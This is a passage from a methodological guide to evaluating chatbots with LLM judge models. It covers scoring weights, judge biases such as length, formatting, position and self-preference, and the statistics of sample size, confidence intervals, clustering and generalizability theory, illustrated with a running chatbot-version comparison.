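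*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. Methods differ in how they treat scores below zero. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to zero before averaging. For HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* limits only the final average to the permitted range. If two responses score 60% and −40%, the first method gives an average of 30% and the second 10%.

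*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing medical benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another, so standards may differ between questions. The objection is fair, but equal weights also need a justification, because they treat leaving out the support number as no worse than using a list.

Evaluators can estimate the weights from people's overall scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with the teaching assistants' marks for the chemistry answers, and the weights were nearly whole numbers for most of the questions. Such weights reflect what the markers valued, which may differ from what the instruction's author wanted.

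A developer can also vary the weights to see whether the ranking holds. In the chatbot example, with every criterion worth one point, the old version loses eight points and the new version loses seven, which gives the new version a lead of 86% to 84%. The old version takes the lead if the support number is worth more than 8/7 of a point (about 1.14), so a small increase in that one weight reverses the ranking.

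## Length, order and other influences on the score

Even when the rubric, scale and weights are fixed, the chatbot's score can have construct-irrelevant variance, which comes from features not mentioned in the instruction, such as how long a reply is or which reply the judge model reads first.

### Changing one feature at a time

In a perturbation experiment, a researcher changes only one feature of a response, one that shouldn't affect its score, and has the judge model score both versions. The chatbot's developer could take 40 warm replies of 60 words and add 20 words of filler to each. If the longer versions average 0.3 points higher, the judge model scores replies higher for being longer. Comparing existing long and short replies wouldn't establish this, because the long ones may also be more helpful.

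Whether a change to a text should affect its score depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues point out that making a text more formal may change a verdict on its tone but shouldn't affect a verdict on its evidence. Under the chatbot's limit of 100 words, a reply can grow from 60 to 80 words without breaking a rule, but one that grows from 90 to 110 exceeds the limit and should score lower. If the instruction only said "be brief", every added word would be relevant. The experiment would still measure how much the rating changed, but it couldn't separate bias from correct scoring until someone decided how much 20 extra words should lower the score.

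Changing only the length is also hard. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes having a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases without altering the meaning. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Three rewrites of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more fully changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both of their length edits from the results.

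### Length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict for all pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

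| Judge model | Preference for longer | Preference for formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the length figures is up to 0.28, so only the first two judge models clearly preferred longer answers. Some of the expanded answers may also have been better.

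In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded responses with a fixed piece of generic text, which was less likely to improve them. They tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks more appealing. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, the weakest judge model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

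Norman and colleagues seem to contradict both studies. For each of their 21 judge models, they correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. They concluded that length bias is now small, but cautioned that they had used only one judge instruction and one measure of length.

A correlation between answer length and a judge model's scores is poor evidence of length bias, because length may be related to quality. An unbiased judge model's scores would rise with length if the longer answers were better, and a judge model biased toward long answers could show no correlation if those answers were worse. On MT-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes. The verdicts of judge models that mostly agree with those votes are therefore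 likely to be related to surface form, probably including length.

The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. If length and verdict were unrelated, a correlation from 2,391 pairs would still typically be about 0.02 away from zero by chance, but 18 of the 21 are within 0.005. The judge models scored the same pairs, so the 21 results aren't independent, but the calculation itself may also have canceled any effect of length. Norman and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders. If their program swapped the verdicts but not the lengths, a judge model that always chose the longer answer would appear to favor longer answers in one order and shorter ones in the other, giving a correlation of zero. Confirming this explanation would require access to the program.

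A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), correlations between length and score were at most 0.15, but answers that scored 7, the maximum, were shorter than those that scored 6.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the judge model's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge model with accuracies of 90% and 70% in these two cases would have a length bias of 20 points. This measure accounts for which answer was better, although one group of pairs may be harder than the other.

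The padding experiments are therefore the better guide. Stronger judge models seem less affected by empty length, but the effect hasn't disappeared.

### Formatting and writing style

Four of Soumik's five judge models strongly preferred formatted answers, choosing them 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, was close to the people at 53%, so these results don't suggest that the preference is weaker in newer judge models. A judge model with this preference could reward a chatbot for using lists when it must avoid them.

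A judge model may penalize style even when told to ignore it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, intending to keep the content the same. Two judge models scored the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table gives the average points lost.

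| Subject and change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Essays: non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays: informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Mathematics and programming: average size of all six changes | 0.07 | 0.13 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing, and programming had no significant penalties.

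The difference between subjects may be smaller than it looks. Most mathematics answers got nearly perfect scores in every style, so small differences would have been hard to detect. The human scores were also given per question rather than per rewritten answer, so the study can't rule out that some essays lost part of their argument when rewritten in slang. Because the judge models were always told to ignore style, the study can't show whether that instruction helped. The results do indicate that the instruction didn't remove the effect, and that the risk is greatest where scoring depends most on judgment, as it does for warmth.

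### Presentation order

When a judge model compares two responses, their order may influence which one it favors. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge model's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

Order can affect a judge's verdicts even if it picks the first and second responses equally often, because preferences for the first position on some pairs and the second on others can cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 points from an even split, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. Some of those changes were probably due to random variation between runs.

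Order effects are smaller in many newer judge models. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of the two responses changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own tests, swapping changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the rate was about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but 38% for GPT-4o mini.

Soumik called order bias negligible, at 0.04 or less for all five judge models, but tested it with pairs of identical responses, which a judge model can easily rate as a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little bias in that test, but its choices were 12.5 points from an even split between the two positions when Norman and colleagues had it compare different responses. Developers should therefore test for order effects on real pairs of replies from the two versions they are comparing.

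### Preference for its own text

Judge models may also favor responses that they or related models wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* using yes-or-no criteria, including IFEval's constraints, for which programs supplied the correct verdicts. They divided a judge's false acceptance rate on its own responses by its rate on responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1.3 means a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of unrelated models' violations accepts 26% of its own.

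On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judge models, but Pombal and colleagues found it statistically significant for only two. The clearest case was Qwen3 235B, at 1.30. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. Part of this could be because a model that misreads a task when writing code may misread it again when judging the code, which would still bias a comparison in its favor.

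On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own responses by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6, after an adjustment for each judge model's general leniency. The two Llama 4 models were less likely to overrate their own responses than other models' responses. These figures are less certain than those for IFEval because the reference verdicts came from a vote among five judge models. Self-preference was comparatively low on HealthBench's instruction-following criteria. Judge models favored their own responses much more when comparing two responses directly than when using criteria or ratings.

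These results don't suggest that self-preference has faded in newer judge models. Self-preference matters more when the developer compares its chatbot with a competitor's than when it compares two versions built on the same underlying model, because those two versions would probably get a similar advantage.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one impression of a response affects its score on every criterion. For example, a judge model might rate a friendly reply as brief because it is friendly. Rao and Callison-Burch trace the idea to a 1920 study of human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that judge models often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

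Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined how judge models used separate criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single output, each judge model compared a system's response with a baseline response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93, so they were almost interchangeable. Feuer and colleagues also fitted formulas to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. The table gives the share of variation in the verdict that the best formula did not explain.

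| Judge model | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71% to 90% |

Criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. The systems in this comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion. To address this problem in essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity could explain, then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated across criteria. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for judge models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. By this measure, judge models have a halo effect, but usually a weaker one than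 people do.

The unexplained variation also has causes other than faulty judging. The researchers instructed the judge models to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task, and a formula with the same weights for every task can't fully reproduce that. They also couldn't extract 8% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1's scores and counted them as ties. Even so, the overall verdict was a poor summary of the criterion scores for most of these judge models.

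Conciseness was a partial exception to the high correlations. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024), an earlier analysis of GPT-4o's judgments on the same benchmark, found that scores for correctness, completeness and style largely moved together, while conciseness was separate. It also found that judge models largely ignored conciseness in their overall verdicts, so a judge could recognize that a reply was too long and still rate it highly overall. Calculating the total from the criterion scores avoids this problem. To test for a halo effect directly, the developer can add a list to a warm reply and check whether its warmth score drops.

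### Remedies

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, or call a tie when the verdicts conflict. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position, but requires twice as many judgments. Soumik found that swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra ties, since judge models otherwise declare too few.

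Some benchmarks adjust for length by estimating statistically what the result would be if both systems wrote equally long responses. This can remove credit for real quality, because a longer response is sometimes better. When Soumik cut off 25 answers partway, the judge models correctly preferred the longer, complete answers 88% to 100% of the time. Likewise, if the new version of the chatbot always gives the support line's number and the old one never does, the new version's replies will be longer because they follow the instruction, and a length adjustment could take away credit they earned.

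Balancing the lengths in a test set can also introduce a bias toward shorter responses. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench limits preferred responses to at most the length of the rejected ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs.

The developer can get a safer estimate of length's effect by adding empty words to the old version's replies until they match the new version's length. If this raises their average rating by 0.05, length probably explains about a quarter of the 0.2-point gap. This estimate applies only to that judge model and judge instruction. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) makes the same point about order swapping and style adjustments, which address bias within one fixed judging setup.

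Blinding, or hiding which system wrote a response, stops authorship labels from influencing the verdict. A judge model may still recognize its own writing, however, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to this ability. The developer can also convert every reply to plain text before the judge model rates it for warmth, as long as a program has already checked the original for lists.

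Using judge models from several developers reduces self-preference, since no single model's bias decides the verdict. On IFEval, a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judge models mattered more than including different families. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels were less accurate than they would be if their members made independent errors. If Soumik's five judge models voted, they would probably still favor formatted answers, because four of them have that preference.

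## How many test prompts a comparison needs

Even if length and formatting have nothing to do with the new version's lead of 0.2, the lead could still come from the 40 test prompts the developer happened to write. Another 40 customer messages would have produced a different gap. The developer can estimate how much the gap would vary by treating the prompts as a sample from the requests the claim is about, which for the release notes are the messages customers will send.

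*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The best estimate may be about the same for both, but the uncertainty interval is wider for the second because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when it is unclear whether they differ on the wider set.

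The calculations in this section hold the judge model fixed, so they leave out the error from relying on a single judge. Anand (2026) shows in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that adding more prompts cannot remove this error.

### The standard error of a gap

Suppose ratings vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of s, and the developer draws each prompt independently. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the sum of n ratings is then n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

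standard error of an average = s / √n.

In about 95% of samples, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the average over all requests.

Both versions of the chatbot answered the same prompts, so the developer can subtract the old reply's rating from the new reply's for each prompt and treat the 40 differences as the sample:

standard error of a paired difference = s_d / √n, where s_d² = s_new² + s_old² − 2r × s_new × s_old.

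Here r is the correlation between the two versions' ratings across prompts. It is usually positive, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. If both versions' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 and r is 0.5, then s_d is also 1.0 and the standard error is 1.0/√40, or 0.158. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.2 ± 0.31, or −0.11 to 0.51, so the new version could be slightly worse.

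If each version had answered a different set of 40 prompts, r would be 0 and the margin would be 0.44. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing as a "free" gain in precision. Here, pairing narrows the margin as much as doubling the number of prompts would.

The developer has to calculate s_d from the actual differences, because the same total gain of eight rating points can be more or less convincing depending on how much those differences vary.

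| What changed over the 40 replies | Standard deviation of the differences | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rose by one point | 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
| Two rose from 1 to 5 | 0.88 | −0.07 to 0.47 |
| 24 rose by one point and 16 fell by one | 0.99 | −0.11 to 0.51 |

The interval in the middle row is rough, since only two replies account for the whole gap.

### Planning for a gap of 0.2

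With 96 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0, the margin would shrink to 0.20. That still isn't enough to detect a true gap of 0.2 dependably, because the observed gap would fall short of 0.20 half the time. The probability of detecting a real difference is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In a bell curve, 80% of the results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center, so the true gap δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × s_d/√n and solving for n gives

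n = 2.8² × s_d² / δ² = 7.84 × 1.0 / 0.04 = 196 prompts.

Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take four times as many prompts. With only 40 prompts, the minimum detectable difference is 0.44, and the developer has about a 24% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2. If the developer did detect it, the observed gap would overstate the true gap by at least half, because an observed gap must exceed 0.31 to be distinguishable from zero.

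Miller gives an example in which detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 969 is too high. With the example's r of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing halves the variance, but Miller reduces it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 727, still more than the 541 prompts in IFEval or the 300 in IFBench. The calculation also assumes that a system's score on a given question never varies by chance, so a real test would need more questions.

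### Pass rates and perfect scores

For yes-or-no results, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of replies. If 34 of the chatbot's 40 replies stay under the word limit, p is 85% and the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 96%. But if all 40 replies pass, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though a chatbot that complies 95% of the time would pass all 40 in about 13% of tests.

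Wilson's method, published in 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate t instead of the observed one. The interval contains every t for which

|p − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t)/n).

If a model passes all 40 test prompts, Wilson's interval for its true pass rate is 91% to 100%. The interval includes 95% because the observed 100% is only 1.45 standard errors away, and it excludes 90%, which is 2.11 standard errors away. If the model passes 34 of 40, the interval is 71% to 93%.

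In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true pass rates. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson's intervals came close to 95% at every test size, as did simple Bayesian intervals that start by treating every pass rate as equally likely.

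Miller recommended the usual formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of questions. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples, so researchers can use them without deciding whether a sample is large enough for the usual formula. Their simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method, because the true pass rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In further simulations with other distributions, the method generally did no worse than the usual formula. For instruction following, the choice of method matters most when current systems pass nearly every prompt, because the usual formula performs worst when pass rates are near 100%.

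When two versions answer the same prompts, only the prompts that one passes and the other fails can show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these prompts is like a coin flip. Even if the new version passes all of them, there must be at least six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (six coin flips all land the same way 3% of the time). A rise from 34 to 37 passes out of 40 is therefore weak evidence, no matter which prompts each version passed.

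Grok 4.20 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 5.8 points on IFBench. If each score is the share of the 300 prompts a model passed, the unpaired margin of error on that gap is 6.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. A paired analysis might show which model is better on such prompts, but it requires each model's result on every prompt.

### Ten criteria are not ten prompts

Suppose the developer scores each of the 40 replies on ten criteria, and 80% of the 400 verdicts are passes. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of 3.9 points. But a confusing customer message can make one reply fail several criteria at once, so the verdicts on that reply partly repeat the same information.

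If any two verdicts on the same reply have a correlation of ρ, and each reply has m verdicts, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten criteria and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The margin grows by a factor of √3.7, to 7.5 points, and the 400 verdicts provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. The developer can account for this correlation without estimating ρ by calculating each reply's share of criteria met and applying the ordinary formula to the 40 shares.

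Replies within a conversation need the same treatment. If the chatbot misinterprets the problem in its first reply, the next three may be worse too. Ten conversations with four replies each contain 40 replies, but with a ρ of 0.5 they provide only as much information as 16 independent replies. The developer should average the scores within each conversation and treat the ten averages as the sample.

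Miller's clustered standard error accounts for related questions in groups of any size. It adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, then squares each group's total. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. With few groups, the method can underestimate the uncertainty. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

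Separate prompts can also be related, for example if the developer writes ten versions of each of four complaints. Qiu (2026) measured the effect of this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score over repeated samples of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The width of the ordinary interval hardly changed, so the share of intervals containing the right score fell from 99% to 51%.

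Correlations vary too much between tests for a developer to assume a value. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for problems from the same template but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. Ten templates were too few to estimate the error well from the test itself. Widening the intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions worked better, and 93% to 98% of them then contained the right score. Neither test measures instruction following, but a set of customer messages built from a few scenarios has the same weakness.

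### More prompts or more replies per prompt

A chatbot can give a different reply each time it receives the same message. The variance of the paired differences therefore has two parts, one from real differences between prompts and one from chance variation in the replies and their ratings. If each version answers every prompt K times and the developer averages the ratings, only the chance part shrinks:

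standard error² = (V_prompts + V_replies / K) / n.

Suppose V_prompts is 0.4 and V_replies is 0.6, which add up to the variance of 1.0 used so far.

| Test | Replies from each version | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, one reply each | 40 | 0.31 |
| 40 prompts, three replies each | 120 | 0.24 |
| 120 prompts, one reply each | 120 | 0.18 |
| 40 prompts, unlimited replies | Unlimited | 0.20 |

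For the same number of replies, using new prompts is always at least as good as repeating old ones, and here 120 prompts are better than 40 prompts repeated any number of times. Repeats still make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive to write.

Miller set out this division, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for many pairs of models on a range of benchmarks. In paired comparisons, chance variation in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can reduce the noise considerably. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of typical models could detect was 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. The split may differ for instruction following, so a developer should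 measure it by having both versions answer some prompts several times.

Rerunning the whole test and reporting the spread of the averages measures only the chance variation between runs. A chatbot that always gave the same reply to a given prompt would show no spread, but its score would still depend on the choice of prompts.

The developer could also remove the chance variation by lowering the chatbot's temperature to 0. Miller advises against this unless customers will use the chatbot at that setting, because it changes the system under test. Lowering the temperature can also increase the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, a system's chance of answering a question correctly ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the question. At temperature 0, the system gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

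### Rewording the same request

Dong and colleagues, who documented the faulty test cases in IFEval, also tested whether systems that pass its prompts can pass close variants of them. They had a language model write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, three of each type:

- A rephrased prompt asks for the same thing in different words.
- A prompt with a distractor has an extra constraint that is compatible with the others and doesn't count toward the score.
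- A reconfigured prompt changes a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or applies the same constraint to a different task.

Another language model, which had access to the scoring programs' code, rejected variants that those programs could not score properly. It had caught 898 of 900 planted errors in an earlier trial.

Dong and colleagues' measure, reliable@k, credits a model for a group of k related prompts only if the model passes all k. With the original prompt and its nine variants, k is 10. They tested 46 models and also had four of them answer each original prompt ten times.

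| Model | Original prompts passed | All ten related prompts passed (reliable@10) | Relative drop | Original passed ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | Not tested |
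| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | Not tested |

The drops don't show that the variants are harder than the originals, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one even if all ten are equally difficult. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. Its actual rate was 78.4%, which is higher because its failures cluster in the same groups.

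Some variants are probably harder, though. Dong and colleagues found in a pilot experiment that asking for "around" a given length was harder than asking for "at least" or "at most" that length. Most models also did better with rephrasing than with reconfigured prompts or distractors. GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants in 90.4% of groups for rephrasing, 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for distractors.

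In the last column of the table, all four models did better on ten repeats than on ten related prompts, which suggests that wording matters beyond chance variation. The comparison is imperfect because the repeats used a temperature of 1, while the models answered the related prompts without random sampling. Ten repeats without random sampling would give nearly identical responses, so the effect of changing the wording may be larger than the columns suggest.

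Dong and colleagues use "reliability" to describe the model rather than the score. If a chatbot follows a request in one wording but fails it in another, reliable@10 could still measure that inconsistency precisely.

Adding variants of a prompt also increases the effective sample size less than adding the same number of unrelated prompts. The benchmark's 5,410 prompts fall into 541 groups of variants, so the margin of error on GPT-5's 78.4% is about 3.5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating error from repeated random samples of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

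### Large samples of the wrong requests

An interval applies to the mix of requests in the test prompts, which may differ from the mix customers send. Suppose a chatbot is told not to use lists, 30% of customers ask for step-by-step help, and the chatbot uses a list in half of its replies to them but never in other replies. Its true compliance rate is 85%. If the developer writes 1,000 prompts and only 50 ask for steps, the expected result is 97.5%, with a margin of about 1 point. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would shrink the margin, but the expected result would still be 12.5 points too high.

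If the developer knows the real proportions, reweighting can correct this. The chatbot complies on about half of the 50 prompts that ask for steps and on all of the others, so the reweighted score is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 100% = 85%. The margin is now about 4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from those 50 prompts. Drawing messages at random from customer records avoids the problem, as long as future customers resemble past ones.

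A sampling procedure that seems reasonable can still distort a sample. For Qiu's coding tasks, choosing software projects with equal probability and then choosing tasks within them gave small projects as much weight as large ones. The resulting scores underestimated performance on the whole benchmark by 3 to 4 points. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of this bias.

### Choosing prompts after seeing the scores

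The formulas also assume that the scores did not influence which prompts the developer kept. Suppose the two versions are equally good and the paired differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the developer drops the five prompts on which the new version did worst, perhaps because they look odd, the remaining 35 will show an average gap of about 0.23 in the new version's favor. That gap is larger than the one in the release notes, and the usual formula would give a narrower margin than it gave for the full set. Adding prompts until the interval excludes zero also produces false differences more often than the stated 5%.

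Testing many versions and reporting the most impressive result has a similar effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% threshold by six, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison, reduced this to about 4%. In real results for six models, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three did after such a correction.

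Selecting prompts by their scores can help rank systems. Anand kept the prompts on which a separate judge model's ratings differed most between systems. In the main study, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variation in ratings on these prompts, compared with 4% to 5% on MT-Bench. However, ordinary prompts from Arena-Hard reached 19.2% without this selection.

The average gap on selected prompts no longer estimates the gap on ordinary requests. Selection can also be unfair to the systems whose results were used to choose the prompts. For example, the model whose failures determined AdvancedIF's prompts is at a disadvantage, partly because some of those failures happened by chance. A developer who wants hard or informative prompts can choose them using other systems' results and finalize the list before scoring the two versions. If the two versions' own scores influenced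 the list, the developer needs new prompts to estimate the gap.

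## Separating the error due to prompts, judges and wording

Adding test prompts gives a more precise estimate of the gap between two versions of the chatbot, but only for the judge model and judge instruction that the developer used. To find out how much the gap depends on those choices, the developer has to vary them, for example by having three judge models rate the same 80 replies.

| Judge model | Old version | New version | Gap |
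|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |

Judge B scores both versions lower than judge A does, by the same amount, so the gap between the versions is the same and the difference between the judges cancels out. Judge C scores the old version higher than the new one. This difference doesn't cancel out, because the effect of changing the judge depends on which version it rates. Statisticians call this an interaction.

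### Splitting the variation into components

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972, estimates the size of such effects for several sources of error at once. The investigator first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as responses or systems, and which conditions could acceptably vary, such as the judge model, the wording of the judge instruction and the run. Every response then gets a score under every combination of conditions, and a statistical model splits the variation in scores into a component for each source and each interaction. Averaging over several judges or wordings divides the matching components by the number averaged, so the investigator can predict the reliability of other designs before running them.

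Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 messages in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three judge models rate each message's appropriateness from 0 to 5, with five runs under each of four wordings of the judge instruction, for a total of 7,200 ratings. For a typical judge and wording, the runs agreed, with an alpha of 0.93. Many studies would check only this agreement, but the variance components look less reassuring.

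| Source of variation | Component | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 | Differences that hold across judges and wordings |
| Response × judge | 0.154 | Judges rank the responses differently |
| Response × wording | 0.052 | Wordings rank the responses differently |
| Response × judge × wording | 0.072 | Particular pairs of judge and wording rank them differently |
| Runs and other noise | 0.108 | Ratings change when nothing else does |
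| Judge | 0.077 | Some judges are harsher |
| Wording | 0.053 | Some wordings produce harsher ratings |
| Judge × wording | 0.009 | Some pairs of judge and wording are harsher |

Harshness doesn't change the order of the responses, so the coefficient for ranking them leaves out the last three rows. With one judge, one wording and one run, it is

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

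The runs agreed better than this because a judge's preferences for particular responses recur in every run. Counting the three response interactions as signal instead of error gives the agreement between runs, 1.367/1.475 = 0.93. If a message had to reach a pass mark, harshness would count as error too, and the coefficient would fall to 0.67.

Kishore then calculates what other designs would achieve.

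| Judges | Wordings | Runs | Ratings per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Adding runs raises the coefficient the least. With one judge and one wording, even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.80 (1.089/1.367). For the same number of ratings, two judges with two wordings each give a higher coefficient than one judge with four wordings.

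The coefficient also depends on how far the investigator wants to generalize. If the same three judge models will always do the scoring, and the investigator does not claim that other judges would agree, the scores are meant to measure the three models' shared verdict. The coefficient for three judges and four wordings then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but it applies only to scores from those three judges.

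Kishore chose the components, so the exact figures don't describe real judge models. Real components would also be hard to estimate from so few judges and wordings; the 95% interval for the judges' harshness ran from 0.02 to 4.1. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends using six to ten. Two experts should confirm that they all ask for the same thing, because a wording that adds a criterion creates a different test.

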